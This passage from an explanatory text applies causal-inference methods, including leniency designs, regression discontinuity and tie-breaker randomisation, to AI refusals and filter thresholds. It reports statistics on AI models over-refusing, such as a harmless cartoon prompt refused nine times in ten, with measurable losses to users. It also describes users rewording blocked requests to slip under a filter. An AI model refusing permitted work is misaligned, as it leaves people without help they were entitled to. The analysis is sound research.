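Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to measure how refusals affect users. For example, ten logged conversations contain an identical prompt asking GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to outline a cartoon episode in which a character hypnotises her cousin. The model refused nine times and complied once. If such conversations differ only in the model's random choice of words, any systematic difference in what users did next is an effect of the refusal.

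The study covers 15 models and 354,127 conversations from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Four models appear in two datasets, which makes 19 combinations of model and dataset, or cells. Kireyev analysed only prompts that an automated moderation tool scored above 0.01 for risk, because refusals occur there. A language model labelled each first reply as a refusal or not. The outcome is whether the user then sent another message.

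Exact repeats are too rare to rely on alone, so the study also compares similar prompts. One method pairs each refused conversation with an answered one that has a similar risk score. Another also requires similar content, measured with an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning).

The main estimate uses every conversation. Let A be 1 for a refusal and Y be 1 if the user continues. Let X be the prompt's content and risk score, e(X) the estimated chance that the model refuses it, and m₀(X) the estimated chance that the user continues after an answer. With n₁ refused conversations, the estimated effect is

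$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n_1}\left[\sum_{A=1}\big(Y - m_0(X)\big) - \sum_{A=0}\frac{e(X)}{1-e(X)}\big(Y - m_0(X)\big)\right]$$

The first sum compares what refused users did with what they would probably have done after an answer. The second corrects errors in that prediction by checking it on answered conversations, with the most weight on those the model was likely to refuse. In one refused conversation about the cartoon, the user left. The predicted chance of continuing after an answer was 29%, so this conversation adds −0.29 to the first sum. The user who got an answer also left, and the predicted chance of continuing was 37%. For that conversation, the statistical model estimated the chance of refusal, e(X), at about 50%, well below the nine in ten observed for this prompt. This gives a weight of about 1 and a correction of about +0.37.

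This estimator is called doubly robust because, with enough data, it is right if either e(X) or m₀(X) is accurate. It still requires X to capture everything that influences both the refusal and the user's next step.

### Results in 13 cells

Six cells were too imprecise to include in the main results. These are the other 13, with effects in percentage points.

| Model | Conversations | Refusals | Effect on continuing | 95% interval |
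|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | 1,226 | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | 537 | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | 600 | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | 898 | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | 540 | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | 978 | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | WildChat, risky | 2,613 | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |
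| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | 1,952 | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | 766 | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | 2,994 | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | 884 | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | 5,943 | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| GPT-4-Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | 2,311 | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |

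Refusals significantly reduced the chance of another message in seven cells, by between 2.9 and 17.4 percentage points. The other six cells show no distinguishable effect, but their intervals differ in how large a reduction they rule out. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini excludes a reduction of one point or more, while the interval for GPT-3.5-turbo runs from a 6-point reduction to a 22-point increase.

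A simple comparison would have greatly exaggerated some of these effects. Koala-13b's users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for the prompt reduced the gap to 3 points, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop sooner whatever reply they get.

Some users also had several conversations, which aren't independent evidence. In the largest cell, 93% of conversations came from IP addresses that appear more than once. If Kireyev had treated all conversations as independent, nine cells would have shown a significant loss and GPT-3.5-turbo a significant gain.

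### Hidden differences between conversations

A subtle jailbreak phrase could undermine the method if the model reacts to it but the embedding misses it, because people who use jailbreaks may be unusually persistent. Kireyev therefore calculated how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn the matched results. The measure, Γ, is the largest ratio such a factor could create between the odds of refusal for the two conversations in a pair. In six of the 13 cells, the result remained statistically significant even at Γ = 3, which is strong robustness by the usual convention.

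This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a large Γ doesn't help if the pairs were poorly matched. Three of the six cells (GPT-4, the earlier GPT-4-Turbo, and GPT-4o on general traffic) reached that level with pairs matched on content as well as risk. The other three reached it with pairs matched on risk score alone, which can pair a request for code to destroy the world with an anatomy question. Two of those three, Koala-13b and GPT-4o-mini on general traffic, show no significant effect in the main estimate.

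The refusal labels could also be wrong. When a second model relabelled the replies, six of the seven significant losses remained significant, all except Vicuna-13b's. However, the confidence intervals in this check don't account for users who appear more than once.

### What the effect on continuing measures

The figures are average effects over refused conversations, but the evidence comes mainly from prompts that the model might have either refused or answered. If a model always refuses a prompt, there are no answered conversations to show what its users would otherwise have done. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky prompts, and nearly half of them had an estimated refusal chance above 90%. The interval around its estimated loss of 24.5 points was 23 points wide, so this model is one of the six excluded cells.

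The focus on uncertain prompts is useful to a developer considering a small change in caution, because those prompts are the most sensitive to such a change. Kireyev also estimated the effect using only prompts with a refusal chance between 10% and 90%, and the results were within about 3 points of the full estimates in all 13 cells. This is weak evidence that the marginal and average effects are similar, because the full estimates partly extrapolate from prompts inside that range to those outside it, so the two sets of estimates would tend to agree anyway.

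Whether a user continues is a poor guide to harm. A nurse and a would-be poisoner who give up after a refusal both count as lost users, though refusing the poisoner may have prevented harm. Continuing doesn't imply satisfaction either, since 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated the request or tried to get round the refusal. And someone who pastes the same prompt into a new conversation counts as having left the old one. At most, the study helps to estimate K, the loss from refusing a harmless request, but it provides no estimate of H, the gain from refusing a harmful one.

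An operator could apply the same method to a different outcome, such as whether experts find usable instructions anywhere in a user's conversations that day. The comparison would then measure what refusals prevent, at least for content that appears often enough to count.

The results also come from older models, in logs from April 2023 to July 2025. The estimated loss fell across three successive GPT-4 releases, from 17.4 to 13.4 to 9.8 points, but the intervals overlap and the users also changed. With GPT-4o, a refusal made users 7.6 points less likely to continue in general traffic and 2.9 points less likely in a sample selected for risky prompts, so the effect depends on both the users and the model. Many users of both platforms were enthusiasts and testers. An operator would do better to analyse its own logs, and Kireyev puts the cost of labelling them at about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations.

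### Prosecutors in Boston

Differences between human decision-makers provide another source of chance, as long as cases reach them at random. Economists call the comparison of strict and lenient reviewers, described earlier, a leniency or examiner design. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) lists bail judges, patent examiners and doctors among the decision-makers studied this way.

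*Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) applies the design to minor nonviolent offences in Suffolk County, Massachusetts, which includes Boston. Prosecutors there take turns at the first court hearing, where they decide quickly whether to pursue each case, and defendants can't choose their prosecutor. The data cover 67,060 cases and 315 prosecutors, who dropped 20% of the cases. For each case, Agan and colleagues measured the prosecutor's leniency from decisions about other defendants, relative to other prosecutors in the same court at around the same time. The share of cases dropped rises by 17 percentage points from the 1st to the 99th percentile of leniency.

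Assignment to a prosecutor who scored 10 points higher on leniency raised a defendant's chance of having the case dropped by 5.4 percentage points and lowered the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 1.6 points. As in a fuzzy regression discontinuity, dividing the second effect by the first gives the effect of dropping a case, which reduces the chance of a new complaint by 29 points when calculated from unrounded figures. Among marginal defendants, about 55% of those prosecuted faced a new complaint, so dropping the case roughly halved the risk.

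This result covers only the 10% or so of defendants whose treatment depended on which prosecutor they got. By the study's estimates, all prosecutors would have agreed to pursue about 73% of the cases and to drop about 18%. The benefit also seems to depend on the defendant's history. Among people with no criminal record, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new complaint by 81%, while the estimates for people with a record were too noisy to interpret.

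### Marginal and average defendants

A plain comparison of defendants, adjusted for features such as age, charges and recent convictions, gives a reduction of 10 points instead of 29. This comparison is biased because prosecutors choose whom to let off, so the 10 and the 29 can't simply be read as the average and marginal effects. Agan and colleagues think prosecutors tend to be lenient towards people at higher risk of reoffending, such as the young, which would hide part of the benefit.

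For a fairer comparison, Agan and colleagues fitted a marginal treatment effect curve and averaged it over different groups.

| Defendants | Effect of dropping the case on new complaints |
|---|---|
| Those let off | −8 points |
| All | −12 points |
| Those whose treatment depended on the prosecutor | −13 points |
| Those prosecuted | −14 points |

So an office that judged leniency by its effect on the people it already lets off would underestimate the gain from extending it to more people. Judging the filter that blocks too little by its poor average effect leads to the same mistake. But all four estimates are only borderline statistically significant, and with some other curve shapes the estimated effect is the same for everyone.

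The size of the marginal effect is also uncertain. It is a reduction of 29 points in the main analysis but 13 on the fitted curve, and five alternative estimators gave reductions of 15 to 32 points. The estimator that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend gave 20 points, or 15 when each prosecutor's leniency could vary by court and period.

Ren reanalysed the data court by court to estimate the effect of making every prosecutor slightly more lenient by the same amount. With a straight-line fit, the 95% interval is a reduction of 3 to 23 points. With a quadratic fit, it runs from a reduction of 33 points to an increase of 9, and with a cubic fit, from a reduction of 79 to an increase of 59. Overall, the evidence that leniency helped marginal defendants is fairly good, but we can't tell from the data how the effect varies within each court.

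A later policy change provides a rough check. In January 2019, a new district attorney took office after promising not to prosecute most minor nonviolent offences. The share of cases that were dropped rose by 6 percentage points, and the share of defendants with a new complaint within a year fell by 3 points. There was no sign of an increase in reported crime.

The effect is in the same direction as the earlier result, but it is implausibly large. The study estimates that the policy reduced the rate of new complaints by 59 percentage points among the people it spared from prosecution, even though only about 36% of comparable defendants who were prosecuted faced a new complaint. Random error could explain the excess, or the new policy may have changed something besides who was prosecuted.

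### Repeating the design with account reviewers

An AI company could use the same design to study reviewers who decide whether to suspend flagged accounts. Accounts must reach reviewers at random. A shared queue, in which the next free reviewer takes the next account, is usually close enough, but the assignment isn't random if reviewers choose their cases or senior staff get the difficult ones. If specialists handle all the biology alerts, the company should compare them only with each other. It can check the assignment by testing whether strict and lenient reviewers received accounts with similar features, such as account age. When Agan and colleagues ran this check, only one of 17 estimates of how defendants' characteristics related to leniency was significant, the one for the defendant's sex.

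Reviewers must also affect users only through the decision to suspend. *Who, Why, and How* (2026), a study of content moderation, found that users were 8.5 percentage points more likely to withdraw after action by a moderation team's account than after action by a bot. The gap appeared for every type of violation. The company should therefore send the same standard notice regardless of who made the decision.

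With only two reviewers, any other difference between them would look like an effect of strictness. Across dozens of reviewers, these differences are more likely to average out, provided they are unrelated to strictness. But skill may be related to strictness. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study in which differences in skill explained about 40% of the variation in radiologists' leniency. If less skilled reviewers make more mistakes, reviewers won't all rank accounts in the same order, which violates the monotonicity assumption.

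Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (*A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design*, 2024) tested the design's assumptions on court data and rejected them for robbery, drug selling and drug possession. But violations aren't always serious. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite evidence from panels of judges who heard the same cases and whose disagreements over ranking were too mild to cause much bias.

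The company would need a lot of cases as well. If suspension has the same effect on every account, then roughly

$$\text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sigma}{d\sqrt{n}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, d is the standard deviation of reviewers' suspension rates, and n is the number of accounts. Suppose 10% of users commit a later violation, so σ is 0.3, and suspension rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. To detect an effect of 5 points, the company needs a standard error of about 2.5 points, which takes 57,600 accounts. If it let a coin toss decide whether to suspend each account, d would be 0.5 and 576 accounts would be enough. A company that is willing to randomise its borderline decisions can therefore learn much more from each one.

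Large teams create another problem if each reviewer handles few accounts. When a reviewer has only ten, suspending one raises that reviewer's measured suspension rate by ten percentage points. Measured strictness then partly reflects how bad the reviewer's accounts were, which moves the estimate back towards the plain comparison. The estimator that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend avoids this by excluding each case when measuring the strictness of the reviewer who handled it. In their reanalysis of patent data, the standard method also made the results look far too certain, with standard errors three to four times smaller.

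### Selective labels

The company also needs to know what happened in the cases that reviewers passed. If it investigates only escalated accounts, it never learns how many of the others were harmful. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* calls this the selective labels problem, in which past decisions hide the true outcome for some cases.

Suppose reviewers escalate 200 of 1,000 alerts, and investigators confirm that 60 of these are harmful. If the company records the 800 alerts they didn't escalate as harmless, its reviewers seem to have caught every harmful one. But if 5% of those 800 are harmful, reviewers missed 40 and caught only 60% of the harmful alerts. A classifier trained on the company's records would learn to miss the same kinds of account.

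Courts have a similar gap in their data, since they can see whether a released defendant reoffends but not whether a detained one would have. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) addresses this with a method called contraction, which uses differences between decision-makers. An analyst starts with the defendants released by the most lenient judge, because their outcomes are known. An algorithm then picks the riskiest of them to detain until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the analyst compares reoffending among those the algorithm would release with reoffending among those the stricter judge released. For account reviews, the analyst would start with the strictest reviewer's escalations, because those are the accounts with known outcomes.

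Contraction can't evaluate an algorithm that escalates accounts every reviewer would pass. Standard statistical corrections often fail too, even when the data include everything the reviewers saw, because some types of case may have no labelled examples. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes learning from decisions that experts consistently agree on. This is reasonable if they agree because of their expertise, but it would preserve any blind spot they share.

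A more direct solution is to investigate a random sample of the accounts that reviewers passed. If the company checks 5% of them, each harmful account it finds represents 20. In the example, if the 1,000 alerts arrive daily, investigators would check 40 accounts a day and expect to find two harmful ones, so estimating the share of missed cases with any precision would take weeks.

Investigators should also check accounts equally closely whether reviewers suspended or passed them. An AI company that monitored previously suspended users more closely would find more violations among them even if suspension had no effect on their behaviour. Agan and colleagues considered whether police watched people with a record more closely, which would likewise produce more complaints without any change in behaviour. Among first-time defendants, the estimated reduction was larger for arrests over which police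 had less discretion, so closer policing is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

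## What happens when the threshold moves

An operator who knows the marginal effect at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't know what would happen at 0.6. Blocking may do more or less good for requests with higher scores. Users may also behave differently once they notice that the filter is more lenient, so even a correct estimate of blocking's effect under the old threshold may not hold under the new one.

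### Policy invariance

Predictions about a new threshold usually rest on policy invariance, which, as explained earlier, means that moving the threshold changes who is treated and nothing else. Bertanha (2021), in *Regression Discontinuity Design with Many Thresholds*, in effect writes the outcome of each case as

$$Y = g(s, A, W)$$

where s is the score, A records whether the case gets the intervention, and W stands for everything else about the case that affects its outcome. Policy invariance means that g stays the same under any new rule. The threshold isn't one of the inputs to g, so it can affect a case's outcome only by changing A. Without some restriction of this kind, as Bertanha points out, nobody can use existing data to predict the effect of a new policy.

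The assumption can fail even if nobody tries to influence a score. In *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, Dong and Lewbel (2015) discuss an exam award that helps students win college scholarships. A lower qualifying mark would create more winners, who might compete for the same scholarships or make the award less prestigious. The award would then be worth less even to students who would have qualified anyway.

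For small moves in the threshold, Dong and Lewbel need only a local version of the assumption. Let S(x, C) be the average effect for cases scoring x when the threshold is C. Local policy invariance means that a tiny change in C does not change S for cases at the current threshold. The effect can still vary with the score in any way.

### How far an estimate at one threshold reaches

Even under full policy invariance, an operator who wants to move the threshold far needs the marginal effect at every score between the old threshold, c, and the new one. Regression discontinuity measures it only at c, so the other values have to come from an assumption or other data.

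Dong and Lewbel get a little further by using slopes. In the regression equation given earlier, Y = a + τA + b(s − c) + dA(s − c), analysts usually report τ and ignore d. But d is the difference between the slopes on the two sides of the threshold, so it estimates τ′(c), the rate at which the effect changes with the score. Under local policy invariance,

$$\tau(c_{new}) \approx \tau(c) + (c_{new} - c)\,\tau'(c)$$

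In the earlier example, blocking reduced the share of users who later send a confirmed harmful request from 5% to 4% at a threshold of 0.5. Suppose this share rises by 0.2 percentage points for each 0.01 of score below the threshold, where nothing is blocked, but by only 0.1 points above it. The reduction from blocking then grows by 0.1 points for each 0.01 of score, from about 0.7 points at 0.47 to 1 point at 0.5 and about 2 points at 0.6. If preventing one offender is worth 100 units and each block does 0.7 units of harm in other ways, the operator should lower the threshold to about 0.47. From the estimate at 0.5 alone, the operator could tell that the threshold should be lower, but not by how much.

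Dong and Lewbel applied the method to a Massachusetts scholarship that waives tuition at public colleges for students with high test scores. At the qualifying score, the scholarship led 7.6% of recipients to choose a four-year public college over a private one. The effect shrank quickly as scores rose, probably because the strongest students could get into much better private colleges. Lowering the qualifying score slightly would therefore reach students who respond more to the offer.

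Estimating a slope takes more data than estimating a level, because small errors in a few outcomes can change the slope a lot. The formula also assumes that the effect keeps changing at the same rate, which becomes less plausible the further the threshold moves.

### Borrowing from a group with a different threshold

Some operators already have data from more than one threshold. Suppose the threshold in our example applies only to free accounts, and business accounts have a threshold of 0.7. At a score of 0.6, the filter blocks requests from free accounts and answers those from business accounts. In *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues (2020) use the group with the higher threshold to estimate what would have happened to the other group without the intervention. They assume that the gap between the two groups' outcomes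 without the intervention is the same at every score between the thresholds.

If 2% of business users whose requests score 0.5 later offend, the gap between free and business users at that score is 3 points. If 3.5% of business users offend at 0.6 and the gap is the same there, 6.5% of free users would have offended had the filter let their requests through. Among the blocked free users, 5% offend, so blocking lowers the offending rate at 0.6 by 1.5 points, compared with 2 points by the slope method.

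The data come from a Colombian student loan programme, which used one exam threshold for the whole country until 2008 and then let it vary by region and year. For students near either of two thresholds, narrowly qualifying raised the chance of entering higher education by 12.5 percentage points (95% interval 1.2 to 21.9). That figure applies only to those students, but assuming a constant gap allows estimates for students between the two thresholds.

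A company with dozens of thresholds, such as one for each country, could use Bertanha's method, which averages the effects measured at all the thresholds, with weights that match the change the company is considering. The method assumes that cases with the same score benefit equally in every group, although their baseline outcomes may differ.

Both assumptions are doubtful for a filter. Business users who send a request scoring 0.6 may be security professionals doing their jobs, while free users who send one with the same score may not be, so there is no particular reason to expect the gap to stay constant or blocking to have the same effect on both groups.

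### Bounds on the effect away from the threshold

An analyst can limit how much the untreated outcome may vary past the threshold instead of assuming its exact path. Sun (2023), in *Extrapolating Away from the Cutoff in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, offers several such limits, including a cap on how quickly the slope can change. In the example, the share of answered users who later offend rises by 0.2 percentage points per 0.01 of score at the threshold. Suppose this slope could change steadily to between 0.1 and 0.3 by a score of 0.6. Between 6.5% and 7.5% of users at that score would then later offend if the filter answered their requests, so blocking lowers the share by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

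The data can't show whether the cap is right, so Sun recommends relaxing it to see when the conclusion changes. Blocking at 0.6 is worth the loss of 0.7 units as long as the share would otherwise be at least 5.7%. If the slope changes steadily, the share could be below 5.7% only if it stopped rising and began to fall between 0.5 and 0.6. The case against raising the threshold to 0.6 is therefore fairly robust.

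Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, assume only that the untreated outcome never falls as the score rises. Under that assumption, at least 5% of answered users at 0.6 would offend, so blocking does no harm there, but the assumption gives no upper limit on the benefit. Data from a second group can sometimes provide that limit. For example, scholarship schemes often set a lower threshold for disadvantaged students, who would also tend to do worse without the money. The better-off students' results then put an upper limit on what the disadvantaged students would have achieved without a scholarship.

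This rarely works for filters, because operators tend to set a lower threshold for the riskier group. The safer group's offending rate then gives a second minimum for the riskier group's rate, not a maximum.

Bounds give the operator a range of possible effects, but the operator still has to decide what to do. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) choose the rule that compares best with the existing one in the worst case consistent with the data. They studied a risk assessment that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, receive before deciding whether to release someone awaiting trial. One part of it adds up points for factors such as past convictions and flags anyone with four or more points as a violence risk. Because the rule is fixed, nobody with four points goes unflagged, so the data can't directly show what would happen if they did.

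The method supported classifying some people as lower risk under several ways of weighing the possible outcomes, but it supported keeping the existing rule when preventing violence mattered most. It produced no useful result for the other parts of the assessment, partly because the 1,891 cases included too few people with rare combinations of risk factors.

For a biology filter, where the worst case is extremely bad, anyone using this method would probably decide against raising the threshold, whatever the data looked like. That is sensible if someone chose the existing threshold carefully, but the method would also discourage raising a threshold that was only a guess made on launch day.

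### Randomising within a band

An operator can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding some cases at random. *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) describes the tie-breaker design, which uses two thresholds instead of one. The filter might block every request scoring above 0.55, allow every request scoring below 0.45, and toss a coin for those in between. The name comes from the earliest version, which Donald Campbell described in 1969 and which used chance to break ties between people with identical scores. Universities have since used the design to decide which new students to offer remedial English.

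The wider the band, the more cases are randomised. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (2018) treats ordinary regression discontinuity as the special case of zero width. A wider band lets the operator measure the effect of blocking at more scores, and so see how τ(s) changes between 0.45 and 0.55 without extrapolating.

Randomising also makes each case more informative. With a sharp threshold, the analyst has to extend each fitted line to the edge of its data, while a coin toss puts both blocked and answered requests on each side of the threshold. If scores are evenly spread and outcomes follow straight lines, a sharp threshold needs four times as many cases from the same band to estimate the effect at the band's centre with the same precision. To measure a fall from 5% to 4% with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, the operator would need about 27,500 requests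 with a coin toss and 110,000 with a sharp threshold.

Each user should get one coin toss that covers all their attempts. If every attempt got a fresh toss, seven in eight users who tried three times would get an answer, and the experiment would mostly measure persistence.

### Randomising the threshold itself

The operator could instead randomly assign each user to a filter with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.6 and compare the two groups after a few months. Researchers have run similar experiments with scholarships. In one Canadian project, some first-year students could earn money by reaching a target grade and others got no such offer, which amounts to comparing that threshold with one nobody could reach.

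In a tie-breaker design, all users face the same policy, so the comparison measures the effect of a block. With randomised thresholds, users can learn how strict their own filter is and adjust. The difference between the groups includes those adjustments, so the operator can compare the two thresholds without assuming policy invariance. Predicting the result at an untested threshold, such as 0.7, would still require that assumption.

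The main drawback is dilution. If only 1% of users ever send a request scoring between 0.5 and 0.6, the effect on a group's average is a hundredth of the effect on those users. The operator then needs about 100 times as many users as it would if it could identify that 1% in advance. Users can also share information, so people with the stricter filter may learn from those with the more lenient one. Assigning whole organisations to a threshold reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

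### The objection to answering harmful requests on purpose

These experiments can mean answering harmful requests that the existing filter would have blocked. In the three-band filter, about 2,500 requests a day score between 0.50 and 0.55, and 5 of them are harmful. If a coin toss decided whether to answer each one, the company would answer about 75 harmful requests a month. Someone hurt as a result could reasonably complain that the company had flagged the request and then decided at random whether to answer it.

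*A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) presents the design as a compromise between statistical and ethical aims. One response is to narrow the band. With a band from 0.50 to 0.51, the coin toss would let through about one harmful request every two days. If the threshold is already close to its best position, blocking and answering are worth about the same there, so the expected loss from the experiment is almost zero. But that calculation uses the operator's current estimate of the harm, and if that estimate is too low, the calculation will understate the expected loss.

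Another response is to experiment only in categories where mistakes do little harm, such as spam or insults. This can show how often blocked users try again, but it can't measure H for biological weapons, and people who want to build a weapon may be more persistent than spammers.

The best response is to randomise only towards caution. The filter keeps blocking everything above 0.5 and also blocks a random half of the requests scoring between 0.45 and 0.50, so nobody gets an answer that the old filter would have refused. Because the effect changes smoothly with the score, results from just below 0.5 also help show whether a slightly higher threshold would be better, although they can't justify a large increase.

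Harmless users then lose out, because the company refuses their requests for the sake of an experiment. Sending those requests to a weaker model would affect them less, but the experiment would then measure the effect of a fallback instead of a refusal. For the most dangerous categories, randomising towards caution is the only one of these designs that meets the objection, since even a very narrow band above the threshold could let through a request that leads to serious harm.

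### An award in Malawi that discouraged pupils

A school experiment in Malawi shows how much an ordinary threshold estimate can miss. In February 2015, researchers offered some pupils an award of about $9.70 if they came in the top 15% in an exam that June. Annual income in the country was about $363 per person. A control group received no offer. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (Imai, Nishida and Okamoto, 2026) uses results from a March 2016 test to separate the effect of receiving the award from the effect of the threshold on behaviour.

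The effect of receiving the award is the usual jump in outcomes at the threshold. To find the effect of the offer on behaviour, Imai and colleagues compared pupils who just missed the award with control pupils who had the same rank in the June exam. Neither group received money, so a difference between them should reflect pupils' response to the offer. Adding the two effects gives the total effect of the scheme on pupils at the threshold.

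| Effect on later test scores | Sixth grade | 95% interval | Fifth grade | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the award | +0.42 | −1.01 to +1.73 | +0.23 | −0.59 to +0.56 |
| Response to the threshold | −1.07 | −1.63 to −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.41 to +0.72 |
| Total | −0.66 | −1.67 to +0.71 | +0.17 | −0.47 to +0.75 |

Among sixth-graders, the harm from the threshold was more than twice the benefit of the award. Discouragement is the likely explanation, since pupils' motivation to study had fallen by the exam, except among those who started out as high performers. June scores were lower across nearly the whole range. An analyst who looked only at the jump at the threshold might have recommended expanding a scheme that did more harm than good.

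The evidence is only suggestive. The interval for the total effect includes zero, and fifth-graders showed little response. A different bandwidth makes the effect of the award in sixth grade statistically significant, but the interval (0.60 to 3.02) doesn't contain the estimate of 0.42, so the correction for bias is large compared with the effect itself.

The comparison also assumes rank invariance, meaning that the scheme may change pupils' scores but not their order. Imai and colleagues tried a weaker assumption that lets individual pupils change places as long as those at the threshold keep the same rank on average. The result persisted under this assumption, with an estimated response between −1.50 and −1.07.

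None of this makes the estimated jump wrong. Regression discontinuity remains valid when people can influence their scores but can't control them exactly, as when pupils study. But the jump doesn't measure the response to the threshold, because pupils on both sides of it were responding to the same offer.

How people respond to a threshold can also determine which threshold is best. *Treatment Effects in the Regression Discontinuity Model with Counterfactual Cutoff* (Liao, 2025) studies Italian budget rules that apply to towns above a certain population. Allowing for population changes in response to the rules, it estimates that the rules would reduce deficits if the threshold were above 4,600 people but could increase them if it were lower. The method makes the strong assumption that towns at the same distance from the threshold respond in the same way wherever the threshold is. For a filter,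 the equivalent assumption would be that users whose requests are 0.05 over the threshold reword them equally often and equally well wherever it is set.

### What blocked users do next

The Malawi pupils responded to an offer that everyone had heard about. Users rarely know a filter's threshold, but they know when the filter blocks them, and some hear about blocks from others. Their responses affect the value of blocking in different ways.

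| Response | If the user is harmful | If the user is harmless | Does a comparison at the threshold detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewords the request and tries again | Blocking prevents less harm | The user loses a little time | Yes, if the operator links attempts |
| Gives up | Blocking prevents the harm | The user loses the answer | Yes |
| Goes to another model | The harm may happen anyway | The user gets an answer later | Not from the operator's own logs |
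| Never asks, having heard that the filter is strict | The filter prevents harm without blocking anything | The user loses the answer without being blocked | No |

Kireyev's study of chat logs showed that users often reword blocked requests. If a reworded request succeeds, an analysis that labels only the blocked message would wrongly count the outcome as prevented.

Rewording can also change which requests are near the threshold. Harmful users have more reason to keep rewording a blocked request than someone with a passing question about chemistry. If an operator lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 and half of the 20 harmful users in that range find wording that scores below 0.5, the filter stops 10 of them instead of 20 but still blocks the same number of harmless users. Policy invariance fails here because the scores depend on the threshold.

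Deterrence makes the filter more valuable than its blocks suggest, but the filter also deters harmless people. A nurse who has given up asking about overdoses, for example, does not appear in the data. Most would-be offenders are probably deterred by a service's general reputation or the risk of losing an account, not by whether the threshold is 0.5 or 0.7. Deterrence is therefore a better argument for having a filter than for making an existing one slightly stricter.

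### When blocked users succeed elsewhere

Displacement, in which users get the same help from another source, can be large enough to change the best threshold. Let r be the share of blocked harmful users who succeed elsewhere and do the same harm. The gain from blocking a harmful request is then

$$H_{net} = (1 - r)H$$

With H = 100 and r = 0.9, blocking a harmful request gains only 10 units. If blocking a harmless request still loses 1 unit, the break-even probability rises from 1/101 (about 1%) to 1/11 (about 9%). Blocking the middle band of the three-band filter, where 4% of requests are harmful, then becomes a net loss.

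| Score | Harmful | Harmless | Net gain if nobody succeeds elsewhere | Net gain if 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 2,000 | 3,000 | +197,000 | +17,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 200 | 4,800 | +15,200 | −2,800 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 9,980 | −7,980 | −9,780 |

The best of the three thresholds is now 0.9 instead of 0.7. The filter would still gain 14,200 units a day at 0.7, so an operator who checked only the total would see no reason to change the threshold.

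The 90% is an assumption, and an operator can't easily measure the true figure because people who switch to another service no longer appear in the logs. A more practical approach is to work out how high r would have to be to change the decision. Blocking the middle band stops being worthwhile when r exceeds 76%, and blocking the top band stops being worthwhile when r exceeds 98.5%. An operator who believes that r is between 20% and 60% can therefore keep the threshold at 0.7 without a more precise estimate.

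Displacement could also reduce K, since harmless users can go elsewhere too. K is already small in this example because it covers only the few minutes a nurse spends finding the answer somewhere else. An operator who had set K at the full value of the answer would need to reduce both figures. If both fell by 90%, the break-even probability would stay the same.

Users who succeed elsewhere may still cause less harm than they would have with the first model, because the other model may be less capable or the delay may give them time to reconsider. Either would make the net gain higher than (1 − r)H.

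Finally, the displacement rate, r, depends on what other companies do. If nine of ten companies with similar models would answer a request, a refusal by the tenth prevents little harm, so the tenth may reasonably raise its threshold. But if all ten have strict filters, the first to relax them causes most of the harm, because blocked users previously had no alternative. A company that uses today's displacement rate to justify a higher threshold should check whether its competitors are about to become stricter.

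### Users who meet the same threshold repeatedly

A block today can change what a user sends next week, and an operator who moves a threshold changes the decision at every later visit too. This is the case for which Ghosh and Wager total outcomes and interventions over time. Let Yₜ be the outcome at visit t, let Aₜ be 1 if the filter blocks the user at that visit and 0 otherwise, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that gives later visits less weight. The dynamic marginal effect is

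$$\tau_{dyn} = \frac{\partial}{\partial c}\, E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t Y_t\right] \bigg/ \frac{\partial}{\partial c}\, E\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_t\right]$$

This is the total gain per extra block over the whole period, and the operator compares it with λ, the cost of one block, as before.

Suppose a block produces 0.5 units of benefit immediately and 1 more over the next month, because some users stop sending risky requests. It also leads to 0.25 fewer blocks for the same user later. Each extra block today therefore produces 1.5 units of benefit for a net increase of 0.75 blocks, or 2 units per net block. If each block also does 1 unit of harm, the immediate benefit of 0.5 suggests raising the threshold, while the full benefit of 2 suggests lowering it. If a block mainly taught users how to word their next request, the immediate effect would instead overstate the benefit of blocking.

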